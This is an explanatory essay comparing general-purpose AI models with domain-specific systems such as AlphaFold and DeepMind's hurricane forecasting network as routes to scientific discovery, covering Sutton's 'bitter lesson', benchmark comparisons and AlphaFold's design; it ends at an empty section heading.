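# General-Purpose AI and Domain-Specific Tools as Two Routes to Scientific Discovery

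## The two routes and the argument between them

Researchers apply artificial intelligence to hard scientific problems in two broad ways. On the general route, developers improve a model's reasoning across all subjects and then give it a research problem. On the domain-specific route, a team builds a system for one scientific problem, and experts in the field shape its data, design and tests. The best-known domain-specific system is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Developers have recently applied general models to proteins too. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described general models that designed new proteins with reasoning and code, and laboratory tests found evidence that designs bound to their targets in five cases.

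Money spent on data and design for one problem mostly helps with that problem, while a better general model might help everywhere. So funders and anyone forecasting how fast science will progress care which route works better.

### Reasoning models, agents, Lean and inductive bias

A language model starts as a neural network that learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. A reasoning model then goes through a further stage of training called reinforcement learning. Developers collect problems whose answers a program can check, such as an equation with a known solution or a coding task with tests. The model writes many attempts at each problem, working at length before it answers, and the program marks the final answers. The training procedure then adjusts the network so that the steps in successful attempts become more probable. In one common scheme,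 a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and each attempt is weighted by how far its score is from the average. If four of sixteen attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so the procedure makes each right attempt more probable with a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one less probable with a weight of 0.25. Nobody has to write out the steps for the model. Over many problems it learns habits that raise its score, such as checking a result or starting again by another method. Whether this counts as "reasoning" is disputed, and Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) calls the science "far from settled".

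An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model writes an instruction, such as code to run or a database query. Ordinary software carries out the instruction and adds the result to the model's input, and the model uses that result to write its next instruction. The loop can run for minutes or days.

Both training and research depend on a verifier, meaning any procedure that tells whether a proposed answer is right, such as a laboratory experiment. The strictest verifiers are in mathematics. In the programming language Lean, a person or a model can write a theorem and its proof as code. A small program at Lean's core checks that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier results, and rejects the proof if any step does not. Formalisation means rewriting ordinary mathematics in such a language, and people still have to judge whether the formal statement means what they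 intended.

An inductive bias is an assumption about the problem that designers build into a model so that the model does not have to learn it from data. For example, when a molecule rotates, the forces on its atoms rotate with it. The true function *f* from an arrangement of atoms *x* to the forces on them therefore satisfies *f(Rx) = R f(x)* for any rotation *R*. Designers can build a force-predicting network so that this equation holds whatever the network has learned, a property called equivariance. Alternatively, they can use data augmentation, which here means training a plainer network on each molecule in many orientations so that it learns the rule approximately.

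### The range between the routes

Most working systems lie between the general-purpose and domain-specific ends. Bespoke models, such as AlphaFold, are at the domain-specific end. They are neural networks designed and trained for one scientific task.

In some systems, a general language model proposes candidate answers, often as short programs, and a program that experts wrote for the problem scores them. The model then builds on the best candidates in the next round. Much of the domain knowledge is in the scoring program. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) reports that generating and scoring many candidates has improved bounds on mathematical problems that had been open for decades. She attributes this to how little computation it takes to check a candidate. In biology, testing a candidate is slow and expensive, and the result answers only part of the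 question.

Domain-trained language models are closer to the general end. Developers make them by training a general model further on one science. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind, for the life sciences, is an example. A general model with ordinary tools, such as code and search, is the most general option. Huxiu's *AI公司竞相布局生命科学，但药物研发的赢家可能仍是大型制药企业* (2026) compares three companies that started from different models: Google from AlphaFold, OpenAI from GPT-Rosalind, and Anthropic from its general model Claude, which it put inside a scientific workbench that connects to research databases and runs code.

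A system can be hard to classify as general-purpose or domain-specific. In August 2026 Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reported that Claude had designed binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, for 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Claude is a general-purpose model, but it did this by running specialist models that protein designers already use every day, as Horsman (2026) points out in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*. It also had a prompt of about 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) on how to run a design campaign.

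A general-purpose model can also be trained on specialist data, which blurs the distinction between the two routes. In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, Tu (2026) gave 22 language models the opening stretch of 668 little-studied microbial proteins and asked for the next amino acid, then repeated the test with shuffled versions of the same proteins. Claude Fable 5.2 got 54% right on the real proteins and 9% on the shuffled ones, and it beat every open protein-only language model that Tu ran. GPT, Gemini and seven open-weight models did hardly better on real proteins than on shuffled ones. Tu infers that Anthropic trained its latest models on protein sequences in bulk, and the pattern is hard to explain otherwise, since almost nobody writes about these proteins.

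### Sutton's bitter lesson

Much of the argument over the two routes goes back to *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a two-page essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton described a pattern he saw repeating over seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into their systems, which is satisfying and always helps in the short term. In the long run, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even hinder further progress. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach that scales up computation through search (trying out very many possibilities) and learning.

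Sutton attributed this to the falling price of computation. Researchers tend to work as if their computing power were fixed, in which case knowledge of the subject is one of the few ways to improve their results. But vastly more computation becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical project. Sutton granted that a researcher could in principle pursue both subject knowledge and methods that exploit growing computation, but in practice time spent on one is time not spent on the other, and people become attached to their approach.

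His examples are chess, Go, speech and vision. The program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Search also succeeded in Go twenty years later, combined with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that encoded facts about words and the vocal tract. In vision, hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes gave way to neural networks that kept only convolution (applying the same small filter all over an image) and a few related assumptions. Even those turned out to be unnecessary. Nottingham recounts in *the bitter lesson six years on* that a transformer, the network design behind today's language models, took the lead in image recognition without convolution after it was trained on more than 300 million images.

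Keivan (2026) looked for the same pattern in physics, in a talk that became the essay *Why aren't there more AlphaFolds?*. The task was to predict how three bodies move under one another's gravity. Five small networks, each with about 37,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), learned from 20 million simulated observations. The best was a graph network, which is designed to represent each body's effect on the others. A plain transformer did badly. Keivan then trained a transformer with a million parameters on more than 60 million observations. The graph network stayed ahead over the first ten seconds of motion, the span covered in training, but the larger transformer did better over thirty seconds. The transformer had the advantage that it could use eight past positions and the graph network could not, and predictions that broke the laws of physics were still easy to find.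 With those caveats, the result is roughly what Sutton would expect.

It also depended on free data. A simulator can produce another 60 million observations overnight, but a laboratory can't. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive AlphaFold was trained on, holds about 200,000 structures, which Keivan estimates took over fifty years and tens of billions of dollars to produce. Sutton's essay is about cheap computation and barely discusses problems where data is expensive.

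### Replies from science and from language research

In the sciences, the evidence on Sutton's lesson conflicts, as two studies of equivariance show. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024) found that networks with built-in symmetry needed less data, as expected, but that data augmentation largely closed the gap. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) reported nearly the opposite for networks that predict the forces between atoms. Their error fell as a power of the computation used, and the exponent was steeper for networks with more symmetry, so the proportional advantage of those networks grew with scale. This contradicts the third step of Sutton's pattern, at least over the range studied, and is harder to reconcile with his lesson than the usual finding that built-in knowledge helps when data is short.

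The choice between scale and built-in knowledge may also be less stark than it sounds. In *The Better Lesson?*, Rieck says it is often "a false dichotomy" and gives the example of convolutional networks, which build in an assumption about images but also turned out to scale. Yann LeCun described them in 1989, but they overtook older vision systems only in 2012, after graphics processors had made them practical to train. A reviewer in the 1980s could fairly have said that they did not scale. Because it is often clear only afterwards which methods scale, Sutton's lesson is more useful for summarizing past research than for choosing a new project.

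Chess itself offers a counter-example of sorts. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, a post by the blogger dbreunig, describes how the makers of the chess program Stockfish borrowed the deep learning of a rival, Leela, but trained a network hundreds of times smaller. They combined it with their own fast search, and Stockfish beat Leela. This counts against bigger models more than against Sutton, since search is one of his two favoured methods. The post seems stronger when it argues that many problems lack the easily stated goals and plentiful data of Sutton's fields.

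Anna Rogers (2026), who studies language models, distinguishes two readings of Sutton in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*. The soft reading is that methods relying on human knowledge have historically lost to methods relying on computation, and the hard reading is that scale is all anyone needs. Sutton had in mind the knowledge of the researchers who build a system. Language models rely much less on that knowledge, but they learn from text that people wrote. Although a Go program can generate its own games without limit, Rogers thinks synthetic text is no substitute for human text, because it can teach a model the form of a summary but can't supply the facts. Sutton conceded in 2025 that language models are "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". Trask, in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, accepts that description and sees it as a strength, since learning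 from what people already know saves an enormous amount of computation.

This point matters more for research than for chatbots. Text records what people have already understood, as Keivan observes, but at the edge of a science there are only measurements that nobody has explained yet. A general model draws on text and may have few of those measurements.

Rogers limits her claim in the full essay, published by the machine-learning conference ICLR. She says that dependence on human knowledge is unavoidable where such knowledge is a large part of what is being modelled, and she sets physics and abstract logic apart. Mathematics may therefore be an exception. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is much like self-play in Go, because the model produces the attempts and a program marks them. But people still have to choose the problems and write the checks, and Rogers cites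 OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who argues that this stage of training takes more knowledge engineering than the first.

### Two claims that people run together

The claim that general learning methods beat hand-built ones is separate from the claim that one general model beats many specialised ones. Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* supports the first but has almost no bearing on the second, because every system it describes was specialised. The program that beat Kasparov, for example, could only play chess. A person can accept the whole essay and still expect the best protein model to be one trained only on proteins.

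AlphaFold does not clearly count against either claim. It supports Sutton's view in part, because it learned from data and beat methods that scientists had worked on for decades, but it also needed many built-in assumptions. Its successor, AlphaFold 3, had far more training data, most of it predictions by AlphaFold 2, and its designers could then replace some of those assumptions with a more general design, which also favours Sutton. AlphaFold's early success is not evidence on the second claim, because in 2020 it beat other specialised programs and no general model competed.

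The second claim also has critics. Orvieto (2026) doubts that progress with biological data can come from versatility alone. He notes that engineers designed the transformer for text and that other fields took it up partly because it was easy to adapt. He would focus on specialised models designed for scientific data. This is more a proposal than a finding, and only direct comparisons between the two kinds of model can test it.

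### What a fair comparison needs

The two systems must attempt the same problem and be scored on the same measure. Protein folding is unusually well suited to this comparison because it has CASP, a blind contest in which teams predict structures that laboratories have determined but not yet released. In *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, CASP co-founder John Moult told Randolph that DeepMind chose the problem because success or failure would show "in a clean way".

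*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) compared general coding agents with AlphaFold 3 on targets from CASP's sixteenth round. The agents could not use other neural networks. Predictions were scored with GDT_TS, a measure from 0 to 100 of how closely a predicted structure matches the real one. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 56.9 with access to databases of known sequences and structures and 24.1 without it. With the databases, agents came close to AlphaFold 3 on proteins that resembled a known structure, but they got less than half AlphaFold 3's score on proteins for which a search found no such template. Either side could cite this study, depending on which proteins they picked and whether they counted the results obtained with databases.

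So a comparison has to account for data, including what a model saw in training. The safeguard is a held-out test, which uses data that the system's makers could not have used to build it. An old CASP round is no longer held out for a model that came later. Ouyang's *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* tested an earlier Claude model with controls for memorisation and reached the conclusion in its title. To control for memorisation, Tu added 56 proteins that first became public in August 2026, after the models' training data ended, and the latest Claude models could still predict their structures. Memory of those particular proteins can't explain that result, though training on their distant relatives might.

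The computing costs of the two routes are hard to compare. The blogger couteiral estimates in *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* that training AlphaFold 2 would cost about $80,000 at 2026 prices. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that Claude was allowed to spend up to $10,000 on each target in the company's binder work. These figures show that a bespoke model costs most before its first prediction, while an agent can run up a large bill on every problem. They don't show which route is cheaper, because the tasks differ. Training the general model also costs money, but that model serves millions of other uses, and there is no agreed way to assign a share of its training cost to one protein.

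Expert labour is the easiest item to leave out when comparing the two routes. Wilke (2026), in *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem*, attributes Claude's success with binders mainly to ESMFold2, a new specialist model that scored the candidate designs. The people who wrote the prompt had specified ESMFold2, so Claude did not discover it itself. The comparison should include their work and that of the scientists who built ESMFold2. General models can also do work on specialist ones. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that a general model had made more than 30 open-source biology models run about four times faster on average, in just under four weeks.

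## AlphaFold and the prediction of protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and most proteins fold into a particular three-dimensional shape that largely determines what they do. Biologists can read the amino acid sequence cheaply from DNA, but measuring the shape takes months or years of laboratory work. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 100,000 distinct proteins had known structures, compared with billions that had known sequences. Even for human proteins, decades of experiments had covered only 17% of the amino acids, as *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports. Predicting the shape from the sequence alone had been an open problem for more than fifty years.

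### Why the problem suited a bespoke model

The Protein Data Bank gave AlphaFold's designers a large set of examples, each pairing a protein's sequence with the measured coordinates of its atoms. The archive has more entries than distinct proteins because laboratories often measure the same protein several times, such as with different drugs attached. Success is also easy to define, because a program can lay the predicted atoms over the measured ones and compute how far apart they are.

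The held-out test was CASP, a contest run every two years since 1994 in which independent assessors score the predictions. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* describes slow improvement from the mid-1990s to 2016, mainly on moderately difficult proteins, while methods still failed on the hardest ones. After two decades of results on the same kind of test, a real advance would be easy to recognise.

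Some earlier entrants simulated the physical forces on the atoms, which took too much computation even for medium-sized proteins. Others looked for clues in the evolutionary history of proteins. DeepMind's 2020 entry, AlphaFold 2, learned from evolutionary data with a network whose design reflects the physics and geometry of protein chains.

### From sequence to structure

AlphaFold 2 first searches databases for sequences related to the target protein, many of them from other organisms, and lines them up so that corresponding positions share a column. In this multiple sequence alignment, two columns that change together suggest two residues that touch, even if they are far apart along the chain. Suppose a positively charged residue at position 20 touches a negatively charged one at position 75. A mutation that flips one charge will tend to push the two apart and damage the protein, unless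 another mutation flips the second charge as well. Natural selection keeps the matched pairs, so the two positions tend to change together across the related sequences.

The network stores its intermediate results in two arrays. One has a row for each related sequence and a column for each residue. The other, called the pair representation, has an entry for every pair of residues, so it has 90,000 entries for a protein of 300 residues. A stack of 48 processing blocks, called Evoformer blocks, refines both arrays.

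Each block uses the alignment to update the pair entry for residues *i* and *j*, based on the sum Σₛ *a*(*s*, *i*) ⊗ *b*(*s*, *j*) over all the related sequences *s*. Here *a* and *b* are short lists of numbers that the network computes for sequence *s* at the two positions, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. The sum records which features at position *i* occur together with which features at position *j*, so it can capture co-evolution. The designers gave the network no formula for co-evolution, but during training they hid some residues in the alignment and had the network fill them in, which it could do better by learning such correlations.

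The pair entries also have to be consistent with one another. If residue A is 5 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) from B, and B is 6 from C, then A and C can't be more than 11 apart. AlphaFold therefore updates each pair entry using the other two sides of every triangle it belongs to. This brings together the numbers the network needs to learn to follow the rule, but doesn't enforce it.

A second part of the network, the structure module, turns the pair representation into coordinates. It treats each residue as a free-floating rigid body with its own position *t* and orientation *R*, which together form its local frame. All the residues start at the same point with the same orientation, and the module moves them into place step by step. It ignores the bonds that join neighbours along the chain, so it can adjust every part of the protein at once. The later stage of training adds a penalty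 for broken bonds, and after each prediction a conventional physics program repairs any that remain.

The local frames also define the main training error. An atom at point *x* has the coordinates *R*ₖ⁻¹(*x* − *t*ₖ) in the frame of residue *k*. The training program computes these coordinates for every atom in every frame, for both the predicted and the measured structure, and averages the differences, with a cap on large ones. Rotating the whole protein doesn't change these coordinates, so predicting the right shape in a different orientation adds no error. A mirror image does change them, even though it keeps every distance between atoms the same. This matters because biological molecules occur in only one of the two mirror forms.

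The network then recycles its output, feeding it back in as input and running again. Jumper and colleagues tracked this process by reading out a structure after each of the 48 blocks over four passes, 192 structures in all. For the bacterial protein LmrP, the final shape appeared within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a small protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, the network rearranged the pieces many times and needed almost its full depth.

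Along with the coordinates, AlphaFold 2 gives each residue a confidence score from 0 to 100, known as pLDDT. The score estimates how well the distances from that residue to its neighbours will match those found by experiment. On 10,795 protein chains newer than the training data, average confidence correlated with actual accuracy at 0.76. A biologist with no measured structure to compare against can therefore see which regions of a prediction to trust.

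### What the designers built in

Biological knowledge shaped most of this design. The alignment comes from evolutionary biology, the pair representation from the idea of residues in contact, and the rigid frames from the known geometry of the protein backbone. But these choices mostly determined which comparisons the network could make easily, and it learned the content of those comparisons from data. For example, it places hydrogen bonds well without a built-in formula for them. The designers also knew an exact physical fact about the chain's bonds but deliberately left it out, because enforcing it would have made the search harder.

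Jumper and colleagues removed parts of AlphaFold 2 one at a time and found that many of them contributed to its accuracy. The alignments depended on very large sequence collections, including one that the team had helped to build from about 2.2 billion protein sequences. Leaving out that collection lowered average accuracy by 0.4 points on CASP's 100-point scale, and leaving out another, of sequences from environmental samples, lowered it by 0.7. Leaving out both reduced it by 6.1 points, mostly because a few proteins lost more than 20 points each. Accuracy drops substantially when an alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, so AlphaFold 2 is weakest on proteins with few known relatives.

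### The CASP14 result and the cost of training

At the fourteenth CASP round, AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. This measure compares the predicted and measured positions of each residue's central carbon atom, excluding the worst-fitting 5%. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide, so the typical error was less than the width of one atom. When all atoms were included, the error was 1.5 ångströms for AlphaFold 2 and 3.5 for the next best method. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* reports that AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 on the summed score CASP uses for its ranking, and the second team scored 92.1. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, two of AlphaFold 2's developers, shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

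AlphaFold was also accurate on proteins outside CASP. Its median error was 1.46 ångströms on 3,144 later chains that had no close relative in the training data. That is somewhat worse than its error at CASP, partly because this test used whole chains, while CASP scored compact sections of them.

Training was small by the standards of current language models. The team used structures released by 30 April 2018 and trained on about 10 million samples, most of them stretches of 256 residues. Training one model took about eleven days on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips, or roughly 34,000 core-hours, and the team trained five. To get more training data, the team also had an early version of the network predict structures for 355,993 sequences that had no known structure. The final models drew three-quarters of their training examples from these predictions and one-quarter from experiments, so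 AlphaFold was already learning partly from its own output before AlphaFold 3.

### What AlphaFold 3 dropped and what it kept

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, drug-like molecules and ions. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler et al., 2024) describes how this wider task changed the design. Frames built around amino acids are awkward for a drug molecule, which has none. The designers had also noticed that removing most of the complexity from AlphaFold 2's structure module reduced accuracy only modestly, so some of the built-in knowledge had added little accuracy even there.

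The designers replaced the structure module with a diffusion model, the kind of network used in many image generators. In training, a program adds random noise to the measured atomic coordinates and the network learns to recover the originals. It learns local chemistry, such as bond angles, when there is little noise, and the overall arrangement when there is a lot. To make a prediction, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in steps. The new module has no local frames or built-in rotational symmetry, so the training program rotates the molecules at random, using the data augmentation described earlier. The designers also reduced the processing of the alignment to four simple blocks.

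Many proteins have stretches with no fixed shape, and AlphaFold 3's diffusion model tended to invent neat structures for them. The designers corrected this by training it also on structures predicted by an earlier AlphaFold version, which showed such stretches as long loose loops. AlphaFold 3 learned to draw them the same way. It still makes some basic chemical errors. In a test on 428 proteins with small molecules attached, 4.4% of its predictions had part of a molecule in the wrong mirror form.

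AlphaFold 3 did better than strong specialised methods in all but one of the categories tested. It beat standard programs for fitting drugs to proteins, even though those programs were given the measured protein structure. This is relevant to the claim that one general model can beat many specialised ones, because a single network for most biological molecules beat networks and programs built for one kind of interaction. However, AlphaFold 3 handles only molecules, and a team of human experts using their own software did better on the RNA structures from the 2022 CASP round.

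The change from AlphaFold 2 to AlphaFold 3 partly supports Sutton's argument that general methods eventually overtake built-in knowledge, because some of that knowledge became a hindrance once the task grew. But AlphaFold 3 kept the pair representation and the triangle updates almost unchanged, again in a stack of 48 blocks, and it still does worse on proteins with few relatives. Its designers say the right framework greatly reduced the data they needed.

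### Data per parameter and the three-body experiment

Keivan's essay *Why aren't there more AlphaFolds?* reports that AlphaFold 2 had only 0.38 data points per parameter. DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that language models make the best use of a given amount of training computation with about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly fifty times as many. The comparison is loose, because a fragment of a word and a piece of a measured structure are different kinds of data, but it shows why AlphaFold 2's designers could not rely on training a plain transformer.

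AlphaFold 3 reaches 20 to 1 only if its predecessor's predictions are counted, as Keivan notes. Those predictions were approximate structures that a specialised model had produced from plentiful sequences, not new measurements. Sutton's essay assumes that a general method can get more data or more experience by using more computation. In this case it could, but only after a specialised model existed to produce the data.

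In Keivan's three-body experiment, where measurements were effectively unlimited, a much larger transformer eventually overtook a small graph network on long trajectories. Two of the other small networks had more physics built in. One was penalized in training whenever its predictions failed to conserve energy, and the other computed motion from a learned expression for the total energy. Both did worse than the graph network, which had no physical law built in and was designed only to represent the effect of each body on every other body. AlphaFold's pair representation is based on the same kind of assumption about residues, and AlphaFold 3 kept it while dropping the more detailed assumptions.

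Neither network learned the law of gravity from more data. Keivan tested them on a sun, an earth and a moon moving in one plane, where no force can pull them out of it. In the graph network's predictions, the bodies stayed roughly in the plane, but the earth moved towards the sun. The large transformer predicted the earth's orbit better, but its earth and moon left the plane immediately. A model can therefore do well on trajectories like those it trained on and still fail on a simple case unlike them. The same doubt applies to structure prediction, because the proteins biologists most want to know about are often unlike those in the archive.

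### Effects on biology

AlphaFold's makers released predicted structures for hundreds of thousands of proteins in July 2021 and later for more than 200 million. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that the rate at which laboratories measure protein structures has hardly changed since.

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, compared AlphaFold's users with similar researchers who had not used it, before and after its release. The study drew on about 5 million publications, patents, clinical articles and protein structures. According to the summary in *Impact of AI on Scientific Knowledge Production*, users deposited 45–49% more structures than matched non-users. The increase in publications was much smaller, at 2.5% for individual researchers and 5.1% for laboratories. Google DeepMind supported the study, but the Innovation Growth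 Lab carried it out and kept control of the method and the report.

An increase of nearly half among users is hard to reconcile with a total that barely changed, unless much of the gap comes from which laboratories adopted AlphaFold. Ambitious and well-funded laboratories probably adopted it sooner, and matching on past records can't fully remove that difference. Users may also have gained a larger share of a total that stays roughly constant because microscopes, beam time and staff are limited. Hill and Stein's result covers the whole field, so it is the better guide to whether AlphaFold increased the number of measured structures.

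The effect on what biologists study looks clearer. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, examined 245,396 structures in the Protein Data Bank. They called a structure novel if nobody had already deposited one with a similar sequence, allowing a year for projects already under way. The share of novel structures had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The decline stopped after AlphaFold 2's release, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points higher than the old trend implied. The trend did not change in this way among papers that did not cite AlphaFold, which makes an unrelated cause less likely.

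By 2024, papers citing AlphaFold 2 accounted for about a fifth of new structures. These structures fitted their experimental data less well than others, probably because researchers use AlphaFold on proteins that are harder to measure rather than because quality fell. The difference disappeared when Sun and colleagues compared structures whose raw data were equally sharp. In the wider literature that uses protein structures, attention to genes without an experimental structure was 5.6 points above trend by 2025.

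Biologists shifted towards novel proteins mainly where AlphaFold's confidence score was high, usually above 70. The shift was largely absent where confidence was low, and AlphaFold has helped research on those proteins much less.

Many proteins work by switching between shapes, but AlphaFold mostly predicts a single shape like those in the archive. Abramson and colleagues give the example of cereblon, a protein that some cancer drugs target. It is open on its own and closed when a drug binds, but AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed form in both cases. Predicting how antibodies attach to their targets is another weak point. Accuracy kept improving as the team raised the number of random starting points from 5 to 1,000, so the best results take far more computation than an ordinary prediction.

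### Structure prediction in 2026

Specialist systems still lead in protein structure prediction. At the seventeenth CASP round, whose results came out in Rome in November 2026, a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places, including those for single proteins and for protein complexes. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026) reports that the team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel and scores their candidates to choose the best. In May 2026, *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) described an open atlas of structures made with ESMFold2, the specialist model behind Claude's binder designs. Wilke considers ESMFold2 faster than AlphaFold 3 and apparently better at judging binders.

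General language models can now predict protein structures without calling a specialized tool, but the coding agents that Zheng tested were much less accurate than AlphaFold 3 on proteins unlike any known structure. The agents also had trouble telling their good predictions from their bad ones. When an agent had made two attempts at a protein, conventional energy calculations picked the better one hardly more often than chance. AlphaFold's confidence score helps users make this distinction, and for a working biologist, the agents' lack of a comparable score may matter as much as their lower accuracy.

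General models look stronger when compared with older methods. Ouyang cites a benchmark in which they beat the best automated methods of the early CASP rounds under the same conditions, though he attributes their folding ability to recall. Tu also detected protein sequences in Claude's training data, which complicates the matter. A model can learn which residue tends to come next without knowing the protein's shape, but protein families leave traces of their structure in their sequences, and a model trained on enough sequences may pick up some of those traces.

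A language model can also learn to predict protein structures directly. *RumiFold* (Lu, Bau and Jin, 2026) further trained an existing chat model to predict structures from its hidden states, the numbers it computes while processing a sequence. The model passes over the protein repeatedly, much as AlphaFold recycles, and can then answer questions about the protein in ordinary language. Its accuracy is comparable to SimpleFold's, a dedicated model that keeps one list of numbers per residue and has no pair representation. Lu and colleagues also found that learning to fold organised the model's hidden states around what proteins do, and the model set new records at predicting function. Because RumiFold needed training on structures, it is evidence that a language model can be the starting point for a folding system, but not that better general reasoning produces one.

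A general-purpose model usually obtains a protein structure by running a specialist program, but it can also improve the program. Large predictions take a lot of memory because the pair representation covers every pair of components, and a system with 10,000 components has 100 million pairs. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had rewritten open-source structure-prediction models to use less memory, allowing a single server to accurately predict structures with more than 10,000 components.

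## Weather and hurricane forecasting

Domain-specific models still lead in weather forecasting in late 2026, as they do in protein structure prediction with AlphaFold. The US National Hurricane Center, which issues the official forecasts for the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, began using AI models in late June 2025. Since then, a Google DeepMind model has often predicted storm paths more accurately than the Center's forecasters. The model is a neural network trained on weather records and doesn't read or write text.

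### Simulated and learned forecasts

A conventional forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state. A supercomputer then solves the equations of fluid motion and heat to predict how the atmosphere will change. Because instruments leave large gaps in coverage, weather services produce the starting estimate through data assimilation, which adjusts a short physics-based forecast to fit the latest observations. Repeating this process for past decades produces a gap-free record of the weather called a reanalysis.

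A learned model starts from the same kind of estimate but forecasts using patterns found in reanalysis data instead of equations. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes the type of network behind DeepMind's hurricane forecasts. Each snapshot of the atmosphere has six quantities at 13 levels and six more at the surface for every point on a quarter-degree grid. With 84 numbers at each of about a million points, a snapshot contains roughly 87 million numbers. The network uses the two latest snapshots to predict the one six hours later. It then treats that prediction as the latest snapshot and repeats, producing a 15-day forecast in 60 steps. Errors can build up over these steps, so in the last stages of training the network predicts as many as eight steps in a row and is scored on all of them.

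Small errors in the starting state grow, so a single forecast can be precise and wrong. Forecasters run an ensemble, a set of slightly different forecasts, and use the spread among them as a measure of uncertainty. For its ensemble, DeepMind trained four networks separately and gives each run 32 new random numbers at every step. The same 32 numbers alter the network's calculations across the whole globe, which helps keep each run's weather coherent from place to place.

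The network learns how much its runs should differ from its training score. For two runs *x*₁ and *x*₂ and a true value *y*, the score is ½(|*x*₁ − *y*| + |*x*₂ − *y*|) − ½|*x*₁ − *x*₂|, and lower is better. Suppose the wind turns out to be 50 knots. If both runs predicted 40, the score is 10. If they predicted 40 and 55, the score is 0, because they fell on either side of the true value. Always making the runs very different would worsen the average score, because both would often land far off on the same side. Over many cases, the average score is best when the spread of the runs matches the real uncertainty.

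A 15-day forecast takes under a minute on one of Google's TPU chips, so large ensembles are practical. DeepMind ran about 50 forecasts at a time in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026. An outcome with a 1% chance would be missing from a set of 50 independent runs about 60% of the time, but would appear in about ten of 1,000 runs.

### One model for a storm's path and strength

Large air currents steer a hurricane, while its strength depends on small-scale processes around its core. Forecasters have therefore relied on coarse global models to predict a storm's path and detailed regional models to predict its strength. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), which accompanied a paper in *Nature* that August, describes a single network that predicts both. The network learned from nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and an expert-compiled record of nearly 5,000 past storms. On storms from 2023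 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. DeepMind equates this improvement to about a decade of progress at the recent pace.

This network forecasts hurricane intensity accurately with grid cells 28 kilometres across, although meteorologists had thought that accurate intensity forecasts needed very fine resolution. DeepMind says nobody fully understands why the coarser grid is enough. The network may have learned from records of past storms how strong a hurricane tends to become in given surroundings, without representing the hurricane's core in detail.

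The model is specialised in weather but fairly general within it. Ferran Alet, who leads DeepMind's cyclone work, told AFP that Google uses the same model for everyday weather and has no hurricane-specific one (eNCA, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026). AlphaFold 3 is similarly broad within its field. The weather network's designers didn't build in the equations of the atmosphere. The main geographic assumption they built in is a mesh of points spread almost evenly over a sphere, which avoids the crowding of a latitude-longitude grid near the poles.

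### What meteorologists contributed

In *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry says that most of the people who develop these models are software engineers. But meteorologists produced the reanalysis and the storm record, and they influenced what the engineers tried to predict. Tom Andersson, a DeepMind engineer, told Fortune (2025) that he became interested after experts said AI models weren't yet reliable on storm intensity. Hurricane Center forecasters co-authored the *Nature* paper, tested the model before relying on it, and still give Google regular feedback.

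Expert judgement also matters in training, because a choice that improves one kind of forecast can worsen another. *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts*, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, compared versions of the Centre's own learned model. Training over many successive steps improved the predicted tracks but led the model to greatly underestimate intensity. A version without that stage kept most of the improvement in track, and its intensity forecasts were comparable to those of the Centre's physics-based model, and better beyond 36 hours.

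Neural networks likely underpredict the strength of hurricanes because they are trained to keep their average error low. If a storm could be in any of several places in four days, a network trained this way does best by predicting a weak storm spread over all of them. That forecast scores well across the globe but is of little use to a coastal town. Someone has to know that peak wind matters and choose the training and tests accordingly.

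### How the Hurricane Center measures errors

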